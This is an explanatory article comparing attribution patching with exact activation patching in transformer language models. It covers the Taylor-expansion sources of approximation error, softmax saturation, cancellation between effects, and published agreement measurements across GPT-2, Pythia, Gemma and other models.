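# Do approximate interpretability methods agree with their exact versions, and how can you check on a given model?

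## What is computed exactly, and what is approximated?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does from the computations inside it. Much of this work starts with localisation, which means finding the parts of the network that matter for one behaviour, such as recalling a fact or picking the right name to end a sentence. In the standard experiment, activation patching, a researcher replaces the value that one part of the network computes, runs the rest of the network, and measures how much the output changes. This measures the part's effect directly, but each part needs its own run. A large language model can have billions of parts to test, so researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates the results of all these experiments from a single set of derivatives.

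Whether the estimates match the experiments matters because researchers use the estimates to explain how models produce behaviours. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that a researcher claims produces a behaviour. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, find circuits by scoring every connection with attribution patching and deleting those with the lowest scores. If a connection has a large real effect but a small estimated one, this method deletes it without testing it. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, make the more general point that systematic errors in localisation scores can lead to a wrong account of the mechanism.

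### One sentence and its twin

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It is the running sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. An attention layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, each moving information from the stream at one position to the stream at another. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately, using neurons that typically outnumber the stream's dimensions four to one. The network converts the final stream into a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities.

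A component is the part of the model being scored, which can be a layer's output, a head, a neuron, or a connection between two parts. Its activation is the number or vector it computes on a given input. In papers that treat token positions separately, one head at two positions counts as two components, which is why the component counts are so large.

The usual teaching example is indirect-object identification. The model is given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" and should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied this task in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 generated sentences. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads by working backwards from the output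 through a long series of interventions.

Testing components requires a second input that differs from the first in a chosen detail. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, uses "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to", where the right answer is "John". The first sentence is called the clean input and the second the corrupted input, although the second is also normal English. The test also requires a metric, a single number computed from the output. Nanda uses the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which should be positive on the clean input and negative on the corrupted one. Wang and colleagues found an average logit difference of 3.56 between the right name and the wrong one, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

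Subtracting one logit from the other removes many effects that are irrelevant to the study. For example, a component that only detects that a name should come next raises both logits by the same amount, so their difference doesn't change.

### The exact effect

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes activation patching as three runs of the model. In the first, the researcher runs the model on the clean input and stores its activations. In the second, the researcher runs it on the corrupted input and records the metric. In the third, the researcher uses the corrupted input again but replaces one component's activation with its stored clean value, and the model recomputes everything after that component. The exact effect is the metric in the third run minus the metric in the second.

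In symbols, let *a* be the component's activation in the corrupted run and *δ* the clean activation minus *a*. Let *M* be the metric as a function of this one activation, with the input and everything upstream held fixed. Then

exact effect = *M*(*a* + *δ*) − *M*(*a*)

Nanda applies this to the residual stream of GPT-2 small, one layer and one position at a time. In the early layers, the effect is at the second subject, the only word that differs between the two sentences. Around layers 7 and 8, it moves to the final token, where the model produces its answer. Positions before the second subject score exactly zero because *δ* is zero there. The two sentences are identical up to that word, and GPT-2 computes each position only from the text up to that point.

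### The estimate

Attribution patching puts a slope in place of the third run. The gradient of *M* at *a*, written ∇*M*(*a*), lists how fast the metric changes for a small change in each number that makes up the activation. Multiply each slope by the distance its number would travel under the patch, add up the products, and the result is

estimate = ∇*M*(*a*) · *δ*

This is a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the metric as a straight line from *a* to *a* + *δ*. Suppose the metric is the square of a one-number activation, with *a* = 1. For *δ* = 0.1, the exact effect is 0.21 and the estimate is 0.20. For *δ* = 2, the exact effect is 8 and the estimate is 4. The approximation error is the exact effect minus the estimate, and it arises because the metric curves between the two points.

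Attribution patching saves compute by using backpropagation, the algorithm that computes derivatives with respect to a network's weights during training. Backpropagation also computes the derivative with respect to every activation, which training code normally discards but attribution patching keeps. One backward pass is enough for all components because every estimate starts from the same unpatched run. Exact effects require a separate run for each patch, since each patch changes the activations in later layers. Once the activations and gradients are in memory, the remaining arithmetic is simple. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of how consistent circuits are, does it in one line of code.

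Because the approximation is linear, its estimates can be added together, unlike exact effects. The estimate for an attention layer is the sum of the estimates for its heads, and the estimate for a head is the sum over its positions. Nanda points out that the sums hold only within a layer. A head in layer 7 may act partly through a head in layer 8, so adding their two estimates would count some of the effect twice.

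Nanda developed the method at Anthropic and gives much of the credit to the team there, Chris Olah, Catherine Olsson, Nelson Elhage and Tristan Hume. The write-up is undated, and later papers cite it as 2022 or 2023. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trace the same first-order expansion to earlier work by Figurnov and colleagues (2016) and Molchanov and colleagues (2017). Nanda proposed the method only as a way to generate hypotheses, by ranking all components by the estimate and then running activation patching on those at the top. In that use, a false positive wastes one patching run, but a component wrongly ranked low may never be tested.

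### What each method costs

For one pair of inputs, activation patching takes one forward pass per component, plus the clean and corrupted passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass in total, regardless of the number of components.

With the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the difference hardly matters. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so patching each one at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Nanda counts a backward pass as about two forward passes, which makes attribution patching equivalent to about four and gives a 30,000-fold speed-up. He also calls the comparison somewhat unfair, because a sensible researcher would not start by patching every head at every position. One can patch whole layers first and split up only the ones that matter.

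Exhaustive patching becomes impractical at the level of individual neurons. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron positions for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a language model from DeepMind. At a thousand forward runs a second, which is generous for a model of that size, patching them all would take a month and cover only one pair of inputs. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) note in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that the compute needed for exact measurement grows with the number of prompts as well as the number of components, and that a claim about a behaviour usually needs an average over many prompts.

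Patching every connection exactly takes even more compute than patching every component, because the number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components. The approximate method estimates a connection's effect by multiplying the change in the earlier component's output by the gradient at the later component's input. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), a paper on circuit discovery, this replaces one forward pass per connection with a small constant number of forward and backward passes.

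### Exact for which question?

Activation patching is exact only in a limited sense. It gives the exact effect of one intervention, on one pair of inputs, under one metric, and that effect depends on all three.

Nanda's twin sentence changes both the indirect object and that name's position in the opening clause. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists alternatives. If the twin begins "When Mary and John" and continues with Mary as the giver, the indirect object changes from Mary to John but remains the second name. Patching between these two sentences will find components that carry the name but miss those that carry only its position. A component that behaves identically on both inputs, such as a detector of English text, always scores zero, however much it contributes to the output on each.

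Zhang and Nanda tested the other two choices. They corrupted inputs either by swapping the key word for a related one or by adding random noise to its embedding. On the indirect-object task the two corruptions picked out different sets of heads, whichever metric they used. On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect among the MLP layers was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped words. As for the metric, they found that measuring the probability of the right answer can overlook heads that push against it. All these disagreements are between exact measurements, with no gradient involved. It follows that an estimate has only one proper counterpart, the exact effect for the same intervention, inputs and metric. (Whether that exact effect explains anything is a further matter.)

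The direction of the patch is part of the intervention, and the two directions can give opposite results. The formulas above move a clean activation into the corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. This tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the clean answer. Noising moves a corrupted activation into the clean run, which tests whether the clean answer depends on the original activation. Suppose a component C is active only when both A and B are. Denoising A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted, while noising A alone switches C off. If either A or B is enough to activate C, denoising A restores C, while noising A has no effect because B still activates C.

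Both formulas also apply to noising if *a* is the activation in the starting run, the one that receives the patch. The gradient also comes from that run. Nanda takes it on the corrupted run and Kramár and colleagues take it on the clean run, so readers need to check which run each paper uses. Reversing the patch flips the sign of *δ* and changes the point where the slope is measured, so the two estimates for a component will usually differ in size too. The gap between a denoising estimate and a noising effect therefore includes the difference between two experiments as well as approximation error.

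### Putting a number on agreement

Suppose someone has both an exact effect and an estimate for each component. Five statistics turn up repeatedly in the literature.

- Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line when one plots estimates against exact effects. It runs from −1 to 1.
- Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks in place of values, so that only the order counts.
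- The regression slope is the steepness of the best-fitting line through that plot, and a slope below 1 usually means that the estimates are too small.
- Top-k recall is the share of the k components with the largest exact effects that are also among the k largest estimates.
- Relative error, as Zhang, Zheng and Wang define it, is the sum of the absolute approximation errors divided by the sum of the absolute exact effects.

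An approximate method can rank heads correctly even when all its values are wrong. For example, if four heads have exact effects of 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −0.5, a method that halves every effect keeps them in the right order. Another method might match three of the effects exactly but miss the most important head by giving it a zero.

| Statistic | Every effect halved | Largest effect estimated as zero |
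|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Spearman correlation | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Regression slope | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Top-1 recall | 100% | 0% |
| Relative error | 50% | 56% |

The two methods look about equally poor by relative error. The first method's errors are harmless when searching for a circuit, because it ranks the heads correctly and a few exact runs would recover their effect sizes. The second method produces a false negative, a component with a large exact effect but a small estimate, and that component is the most important head. Correlation doesn't detect errors of scale, so the first method gets a perfect score even though every estimate is off by half.

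## Where does the approximation error come from?

The size of the approximation error depends on how far the patch moves the activation and how the metric bends along the way.

### The Taylor expansion of the error

When the activation is a single number, the second derivative *M*″ measures how fast the slope of the metric changes. The first term in the Taylor expansion of the exact effect is the estimate, *M*′(*a*)*δ*, and the second is ½*M*″(*a*)*δ*². In the earlier example, where the metric is the square of the activation, *M*″ equals 2 everywhere, so the second term is *δ*². It equals 0.01 for a patch of 0.1 and 4 for a patch of 2, which are exactly the errors in that example.

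An activation in a real model contains many numbers, so the second derivative becomes a square table called the Hessian, *H*, with one row and one column for each number. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the rate at which the slope for number *i* changes as number *j* changes. The diagonal entries describe how the metric curves when one number changes alone, and the other entries describe interactions between pairs of numbers.

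Interactions can produce an error even if the metric is linear in each number separately. Suppose the metric is the product of two numbers and the patch moves both from 0 to 1. The exact effect is 1, but the estimate is 0 because changing either number alone leaves the product at 0. Nanda gives a real example from the indirect-object circuit, where the name mover heads copy the right name to the output. Where they attend depends on the combination of which name the sentence repeats and which name is at each position. A linear approximation can estimate the effect of each but leaves out the interaction.

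Multiplying the Hessian by the patch on both sides, written *δ*ᵀ*Hδ*, adds up its entries, weighting each by how far the patch moves the two numbers involved. The result is a single number, the curvature of the metric in the direction of the patch. Zhang and Wang write the full error as

approximation error = ½ *δ*ᵀ*Hδ* + Φ(*δ*), where |Φ(*δ*)| ≤ *L*₃‖*δ*‖³ / 6

Here ‖*δ*‖ is the length of the patch, and Φ is the part that the curvature at the starting point doesn't account for. The Hessian changes at a rate of at most *L*₃, so after a fraction *t* of the patch it differs from its starting value by at most *L*₃*t*‖*δ*‖. The remainder Φ is the integral of (1 − *t*) *δ*ᵀ[*H*(*a* + *tδ*) − *H*(*a*)]*δ* from *t* = 0 to 1. Substituting the bound into this integral gives |Φ| ≤ *L*₃‖*δ*‖³/6, because the integral of *t*(1 − *t*) over the same range is 1/6.

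The powers of *δ* explain why the approximation tends to be less accurate for large patches than for small ones. If a patch doubles in length, the estimate doubles, the quadratic term becomes four times as large, and the bound on the remainder becomes eight times as large. So for small patches, doubling the length roughly doubles the error as a share of the estimate.

The bound requires a smooth metric. Softmax is smooth, and so are GELU and SiLU, activation functions common in language models. The older ReLU function outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so it has a kink at zero. A patch that moves a neuron's input across zero therefore causes an error, even though the second derivative is zero on both sides.

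Zhang and Wang tested the bound on attention heads by computing the curvature at the start, middle and end of each patch and estimating *L*₃ from the differences. The bound held for 82% of head-and-prompt pairs in GPT-2 small and 95% in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. It would always hold with the true *L*₃, so the failures mean that three points were too few to catch the fastest change in curvature. Most of the failures in GPT-2 were in the first layer. The bound was also loose, typically 3.4 times the actual remainder in GPT-2 and 7.6 times in Gemma, so it is more useful for understanding how errors grow than for predicting the error of a particular head.

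Patch lengths also aren't comparable across models. The median patch was more than six times as long in Gemma as in GPT-2, yet the bound held more often in Gemma. The relevant quantity is the length of the patch relative to the distance over which the curvature changes.

If the patch is long by that standard, the quadratic term no longer describes the error. This happened in Zhang and Wang's experiment on the indirect-object task in Pythia-410M, an open language model with 410 million parameters. For the five heads with the largest effects, adding the quadratic term to the estimates raised the average error from 22% to 47% of the range of exact effects, when it should have reduced the error.

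### Saturation

A function can be almost flat at the start of a patch and steep further along, as the softmax inside an attention head often is. The head scores each position it can attend to by comparing that position's key vector with the current position's query vector. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1, and the head copies information from each position in proportion to its weight.

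Kramár and colleagues point out that if only one key changes, softmax reduces to a sigmoid, the S-shaped function *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ). With two keys, *x* is the difference between their scores. With more keys, the others are equivalent to a single key whose score is the logarithm of the sum of their exponentiated scores.

Suppose a key's attention score starts 6 points ahead, so its attention weight is 0.9975. The slope of the sigmoid is the weight times one minus the weight, here about 0.0025. A patch then moves the gap from 6 to −2, and the weight falls to 0.119, an exact change of −0.878. The approximation multiplies the starting slope by the change in the gap, so it estimates −8 times 0.0025, or −0.020, which is about 2% of the exact change.

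Patching the same component between the same two inputs, but in the other direction, gives a very different result. At a gap of −2 the slope is 0.105, so the estimate for a patch to 6 is +0.84, close to the exact change of +0.878. The table adds two shorter patches and shows how much of each error comes from the quadratic term.

| Gap before and after | Exact change in weight | Estimate | Approximation error | Quadratic term |
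|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to −1.5 | +0.063 | +0.052 | +0.011 | +0.010 |
| −2 to 2 | +0.762 | +0.420 | +0.342 | +0.640 |
| −2 to 6 | +0.878 | +0.840 | +0.038 | +2.559 |
| 6 to −2 | −0.878 | −0.020 | −0.859 | −0.079 |

The quadratic term accounts for nearly all of the error for the shortest patch, as expected from the expansion, but only 9% for the patch from 6 to −2. The sigmoid's slope and curvature are both tiny at 6, so a test based only on the starting point can miss a saturated component.

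The estimate for the patch from −2 to 6 is good partly by luck. The slope starts at 0.105, rises to 0.25 and falls again, and its average over the path is 0.110, close to its starting value. A patch from −2 to 2 is half as long, but its error is nine times as large. Errors grow steadily with patch size only while patches are small. For a patch from −2 to 20, the estimated change is +2.31, which is impossible because an attention weight can't exceed 1.

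Nanda expected this asymmetry. The estimate is near zero when a patch starts in a flat region and moves out of it, and too large when a patch ends in one. He considers the second error much less harmful because it leads to false positives rather than false negatives. He also expected attribution patching to work for moderate changes, such as an attention weight going from 0.3 to 0.7. For a sigmoid, the estimated change is 0.36 and the exact change is 0.40.

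Other parts of a transformer have flat regions too. GELU is nearly flat for very negative inputs, so a neuron with such an input has almost no gradient. The log-probability of a token is nearly flat once the model assigns it a probability close to 1. The logit difference avoids this last problem because it doesn't pass through the final softmax.

Kramár and colleagues found signs of attention saturation in Pythia-12B, a larger model in the same family as Pythia-410M. On one pair of prompts, where the model had to name the country of Barcelona or of Beijing, they compared each component's rank by exact effect with its rank by estimated effect. Many of the false negatives were queries and keys whose patches greatly changed an attention weight. When they recomputed the softmax exactly for each query and key, and kept the linear approximation for the rest of the network, many of the false negatives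 disappeared. Nothing else had changed, so approximating the softmax must have caused those errors.

### Cancellation

A small error in one part of a component's effect can also hide the whole effect. A component affects the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later layers compute. Suppose its direct effect is +1.0 and its indirect effect is −0.8, for a total of 0.2. If attribution patching gets the direct effect right but overestimates the magnitude of the indirect effect by 25%, the indirect estimate is −1.0 and the total is zero, so a component with a real effect drops to the bottom of the ranking. If it underestimates that magnitude by 25%, the total is 0.4, twice the exact effect.

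This can happen even if nothing in the network is strongly nonlinear. The indirect part is four times the size of the total effect that remains after cancellation, so even a modest error in the indirect part becomes a percentage error four times as large in the total.

Opposing effects can arise because later components compensate for changes in earlier ones. In GPT-2 small, for instance, disabling a name mover head causes other heads, called backup heads, to take over part of its function. Nanda found that backup heads can also cause false positives. Their nonlinear responses largely cancel over the full step from the corrupted to the clean activation, but not partway along it. The slope at the starting point can therefore give a backup head a large estimate even though its exact effect is small.

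Kramár and colleagues checked whether cancellation explained some of their false negatives by dividing the size of a neuron's direct effect by the size of its total effect. A ratio well above 1, such as the 5 in the worked example, means that an indirect effect must be offsetting most of the direct one. They looked at the worst neuron false negatives in Pythia-12B that improved when they blocked the gradient through one layer at a time. Three of these had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect.

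If the direct and total effects have the same sign, a direct-to-total ratio of 5.35 means that the indirect effect is 4.35 times the total, in the opposite direction. Overestimating the indirect effect by 23% would then reduce the estimate of the total effect to zero. At a ratio of 12.2, a 9% overestimate would do the same. The third neuron has no direct effect, so any cancellation there must be between different indirect paths. Two neurons on one pair of prompts show that direct and indirect effects can nearly cancel in a real model, but not how often they do.

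Effects can also cancel across prompts. A component may raise the metric on one prompt and lower it on another, so its average effect is near zero. Kramár and colleagues often saw this on the indirect-object task, so they average the absolute values of the estimates. Direct and indirect effects can also cancel each other, but this tends to depend on the particular pair of prompts. Averaging over many pairs reduces the problem because a component hidden on one pair will usually show up on others.

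### Normalization and the size of a patch

Activations have no natural unit of size, so the common claim that attribution patching works for small patches needs a reference point. In a transformer, that reference point is the length of the residual stream, because a normalization step such as LayerNorm rescales the stream to a standard length before each attention or MLP layer. A patch that would greatly change the direction of a short stream may barely change the direction of a long one.

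Nanda works out that the derivative along the residual stream's own direction is zero, because moving the stream that way changes only its length, and normalization undoes that change. Moving the stream at right angles to that direction doesn't change its length to first order, so normalization acts as a fixed scaling in the derivative.

A stream of two numbers, (1, 0), shows the consequence. Normalization rescales the stream to length 1, and the metric is the second number minus the first after rescaling. Adding 0.1 to the second number has an exact effect of 0.104 and an estimated effect of 0.100. Replacing the whole stream with (0, 1) moves the metric from −1 to +1, an exact effect of 2, but the estimate is only 1. This patch adds 1 to the second number and subtracts 1 from the first. The subtraction is along the direction of the original stream, where the derivative is zero, so the estimate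 includes the effect of adding the new content but not of removing the old.

Replacing a single head's output usually doesn't cause this problem. The output is a small part of the residual stream, and unrelated vectors are nearly orthogonal in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Replacing the entire stream is the worst case, because the old and new streams may have similar lengths but point in quite different directions.

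This fits what Nanda saw in GPT-2 small, where the estimates were good for heads and most layer outputs but poor for whole residual streams and the first MLP layer. He had expected the estimates to be almost perfect for streams near the last layer, because the logits are a linear function of the final stream apart from normalization, but normalization alone was enough to make them inaccurate. A whole stream also carries many pieces of information, so patching it brings in interactions that a linear approximation leaves out.

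The first MLP layer writes to the residual stream when it contains little else, so the layer's output is relatively large. Nanda suggests a second reason for the error: in GPT-2 small, this layer seems to act as an extension of the token embedding, giving later layers a richer representation of each token. There are only about 50,000 possible tokens, and a point halfway between the representations of "John" and "Mary" doesn't correspond to any of them, so there is little reason to expect the metric to change linearly between the two.

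### Does the error start inside the component or after it?

The saturation described so far occurs in the first function that a component feeds into, which is the softmax for a query or key and the activation function for a neuron. Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes instead from the downstream network, meaning everything after the patched component, and that corrections based on a component's own nonlinearity miss this error.

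Zhang and Wang's main evidence comes from neurons. Let *z* be a neuron's pre-activation, the input to its activation function *f*. The local curvature is *f*″(*z*), the second derivative of the activation function alone. The network curvature is the second derivative of the metric with respect to *z*, taken through the whole network. Across three model families, the network curvature was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the correlation between them was only 0.04. Adding ½*f*″(*z*)*δ*² to correct the estimates raised the error above 750%, far higher than with no correction.

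These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the local formula leaves out a factor. Write *G* for the metric as a function of the neuron's output. The chain rule then gives

*M*″(*z*) = *G*′ · *f*″(*z*) + *G*″ · *f*′(*z*)²

The first term is the neuron's own curvature multiplied by *G*′, the slope of the metric with respect to the neuron's output. The second term contains the downstream curvature, *G*″. Zhang and Wang compare *M*″ with *f*″ alone. Their local correction also omits *G*′, so it adds a change in the neuron's output to an estimate of a change in the metric, even though the two are different quantities on different scales.

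An invented example shows the effect of leaving out *G*′. Suppose a patch changes a neuron's output by 1.5, of which 1.0 comes from the slope of *f* and 0.5 from its curvature, and the rest of the network is linear with *G*′ = 0.04. The exact effect is 0.06 and the estimate is 0.04, an error of 33% that comes entirely from the neuron. A proper local correction adds 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02 and removes the error. The formula without *G*′ adds 0.5 and gives 0.54, an error of 800%. The missing *G*′ could also explain the low correlation, because if *G*′ varies a lot between neurons, *M*″ and *f*″ can be almost unrelated even when the downstream network has no curvature.

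Other measurements in Zhang and Wang's paper suggest that, for pre-activation neurons, the local part of the error is larger than the downstream part. Zhang and Wang also patched neurons after the activation function, so that only the downstream network could cause errors. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% before the activation function and 4.3% after it. In Pythia-2.8B, it was 35.4% before and 6.2% after. If downstream curvature were the main cause, moving the patch past the activation function shouldn't have reduced the error so much.

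The effect of adding the quadratic term supports the same conclusion. It reduced the pre-activation error in Pythia-410M from 35.2% to 11.7%, but the post-activation error only from 4.3% to 4.0%. After the activation function, the quadratic term contains only downstream curvature, and there was evidently little of it to correct.

A third result comes from neurons in layer 23 of Pythia-410M, the last of the model's 24 layers if layers are counted from zero, as they are in the software used. Only a normalization step and a linear readout then separate these neurons from the raw logits. Their error on a raw logit was still 33%, close to the figure for neurons across the model. Normalization can hardly account for an error of that size, because a single neuron is a small part of the residual stream. The error rose to 41% when measured on the log-probability, which adds the final softmax, but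 the confidence intervals overlapped.

Kramár and colleagues had already concluded that, for neurons, the estimate is better after the activation function than before it. Patching at either point is the same intervention, so the exact effect is the same, but the path to the metric is more linear from the later point. The post-activation estimate multiplies *G*′ by the actual change in the neuron's output, so it handles the local nonlinearity exactly. The ordinary backward pass already provides *G*′.

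For attention head outputs, any approximation error must come from later in the network, because the head has already applied its softmax and its output enters the residual stream through a linear map. The estimates of *L*₃ in GPT-2 small are consistent with this. Their median falls from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last, so curvature changes less along the patch when fewer layers remain. Gemma-2-2B shows no such steady decline, so the pattern may depend on the architecture.

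The two accounts are compatible because they apply to different types of component. Queries, keys and pre-activation neurons feed directly into a nonlinear function, which can cause most of the error. Head outputs and post-activation neurons come after their own nonlinearity, so their error comes only from the network downstream.

Downstream errors may also come from saturation. A head in an early layer changes the queries and keys of later heads. If one of those later heads has a saturated softmax, almost no gradient passes back through its attention weights, so the estimate for the early head is too small. Recomputing the early head's own softmax would not correct this error.

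The effect of head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small may be underestimated because the softmax in a later head is saturated. Head 11 detects repeated words and has the seventh-largest exact effect on the indirect-object task, but it ranks 27th by estimated effect. Zhang and Wang report an exact effect of 0.765 and an estimate of 0.174. Adding the quadratic term raises the estimate to 0.404, so the curvature at the starting point accounts for less than half of the shortfall. A saturated softmax would produce this pattern, but confirming it would require patching head 11 and checking whether any later attention weight moves away from 0 or 1.

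## How well do the two agree in language models?

In published comparisons, agreement between attribution patching and activation patching ranges from almost perfect to poor. The correlation between estimates and exact effects is above 0.999 for sparse features in GPT-2 small, but the average error can reach 69% of the full range of effects for the five most important attention heads in a factual-recall task. The results differ mainly because researchers tested different types of components and different tasks, but also because they reported different statistics.

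### Early comparisons in small models

The oldest comparison is Nanda's own, on GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task. The estimates were good for head outputs but poor for residual streams and the first MLP layer. Nanda also plotted the query, key, value and attention pattern of each head, and judged the estimates good for all of these. The results were much the same whether he patched one position at a time or all positions together. The estimates also recovered the broad outline of the known circuit. Even for the residual stream, where the estimates were badly wrong, he found that they still showed roughly how information moved. His evidence is a set of scatter plots without correlation coefficients, for one small model and one task.

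In 2023, Syed and colleagues measured agreement for connections between components in a four-layer, attention-only transformer that completes Python docstrings. The model is small enough to patch every connection exactly. Attribution patching's estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects (R² = 0.27, a correlation of 0.52). The best-fitting line for predicting exact effects from estimates had a slope of 0.531, so they concluded that attribution patching overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

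The slope doesn't support that conclusion for connections in general. In a least-squares fit, the slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. Dividing 0.531 by 0.52 gives 1.02, so the exact effects and the estimates are almost equally spread out. Fitting the estimates as a function of the exact effects would give a slope of 0.51 (the squared correlation, 0.27, divided by 0.531), and the same reasoning would imply that the estimates are about half as large as the exact effects. Both slopes are low because the points scatter widely.

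Syed and colleagues have direct evidence that the approximation overestimates the effects of the outliers on their plot. They recorded the metric as they gradually moved the activation of each of these connections from its clean to its corrupted value. The curve was steep at first and then flattened, so extrapolating from the slope at the starting point gave too large a change.

Despite the weak correlation, attribution patching recovered known circuits better on average than ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), an earlier search method that uses activation patching. Syed and colleagues tested both on the indirect-object task, the docstring task and Greater-Than. In Greater-Than, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should prefer endings above 32. They varied how many connections each method kept and counted how many of those belonged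 to the circuit earlier researchers had identified. Attribution patching separated circuit connections from the rest best on two of the three tasks.

Estimates can correlate weakly with exact effects and still recover a circuit well, because recovery only requires the circuit's connections to rank above the others. Suppose a network has eight connections. The four in the circuit have exact effects of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, and the other four have no effect. If the estimates are 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 2.0 for the circuit and zero for the rest, R² is only 0.02, but every circuit connection still ranks above the rest. The overestimate of 2.0 lowers R² but doesn't harm recovery, because that connection is in the circuit. The real estimates on the indirect-object task show a similar separation, with only six connections outside the known circuit scoring above 0.25 or below −0.25.

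The recovery test also compares each method with circuits that people found by hand, rather than with exact effects. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that these circuits are imperfect, and a method can score well without being close to the exact effects. ACDC also doesn't simply rank connections by exact effect. It removes connections as it works recursively through the network, so its later measurements depend on what it has already removed. Attribution patching's better score than ACDC is therefore evidence that it is useful for finding circuits, but not that its estimates are accurate. On the docstring task, running ACDC on the connections kept by attribution patching improved recovery further.

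ACDC did better than attribution patching on the remaining task when it used KL divergence as its metric, which measures how far the patched model's output distribution is from the original. Attribution patching can't use this metric because the divergence is zero before the patch and can never be negative. This makes the starting point a minimum, where the gradient is zero, so every estimate is zero too, whatever the exact effects are.

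### How far down the list are the important components?

A researcher who checks only the top of the ranking with activation patching can tolerate errors in the estimated values, but will miss an important component ranked far down the list. To measure this problem, Kramár and colleagues ranked components by estimated effect, ran activation patching on them in that order, and counted the forward passes needed to measure all of the *K* components with the largest exact effects. A perfect ranking takes *K* passes. If nine of the ten most important components are at the top of the list but the tenth is at position 5,000, finding all ten takes about 5,000 passes.

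A 2024 study ran this test on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The components were neurons after the activation function in one set of experiments, and the query, key, value and output of each head in another. Each component counted separately at every token position. Attribution patching beat three other methods: patching components in random order, patching whole blocks of components and then splitting up those with large effects, and patching random subsets to compare the average result with and without each component.

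Its misses among saturated queries and keys in Pythia-12B seem to conflict with Nanda's good results for the same components in GPT-2 small, but the two tests differed. Pythia-12B is about a hundred times as large, and its patches went in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. The type of plot may matter too, because a few false negatives among hundreds of points are easy to overlook on a scatter plot of values but stand out on a plot of ranks.

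Kramár and colleagues also relaxed the target from finding all of the top components to finding 90%. This showed that the false negatives remaining after they corrected the method were a small minority. Even when a ranking is almost entirely right, finding every top component can therefore take a lot of compute.

These results come mostly from carefully matched prompts, such as the Barcelona and Beijing pair. Such pairs may make the approximation look more accurate than it usually is, because they change little else in the network. So Kramár and colleagues also patched activations between two unrelated text fragments, one about a festival and one about regulations. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective. They call this tentative evidence that the method doesn't depend on a clean circuit or a well-matched pair, though the result comes from a single pair of fragments.

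The method also stayed accurate when the researchers averaged over many prompts. One set had 120 indirect-object pairs built from six names, and another had prompts that call for "a" or "an". They caution that they could test only a few kinds of prompt because exact effects take a lot of compute to calculate.

### Errors on the most important heads

By 2026, researchers had measured the agreement in several model families. Zhang and Wang measured the error of uncorrected attribution patching for attention heads in 14 combinations of model and task. They measured effects on the log-probability of the correct next token. For the five heads with the largest exact effects, they averaged the absolute error and divided it by the difference between the highest and lowest exact effects.

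| Model | Indirect object | Greater-Than | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18.1% (100) | 44.1% (200) | – |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3% (280) | 35.7% (200) | 68.7% (55) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% (50) | – | 41.6% (35) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.5% (50) | 7.4% (50), doubtful | 51.7% (55) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% (50) | 19.5% (200) | 53.2% (55) |
| Gemma-2-9B | – | – | 60.8% (55) |

*Average error on the five most important heads, as a share of the range of exact effects. The number of prompts is in brackets.*

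An error of 50% or more on this scale is very large. If the five largest effects were 100%, 80%, 60%, 50% and 40% of the range, estimating all five as zero would give an error of 66%. So on factual recall, you may learn little from the estimates about how large the most important effects are.

The error depends at least as much on the task as on the model. Across five models, errors on the indirect-object task range from 15% to 22%, while errors on factual recall range from 42% to 69%. In each of the four models with figures for both, the error on factual recall is about three times as large. Within Gemma-2-2B alone, the error ranges from 7% to 52%. Error shows no clear trend with model size on either task. On factual recall, the smallest model tested has the largest error, but the biggest model in the table has the second-largest.

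Part of the apparent effect of the task could come from how Zhang and Wang corrupted the prompts. They swapped names on the indirect-object task and replaced the token at position 3 with a random one on the other two. The type of corruption alone can change the error a good deal. In their separate test on Gemma-2-2B, the median error over all heads was 7.4% with a random token, 16.1% with activations from a different prompt, and 18.3% with activations set to zero.

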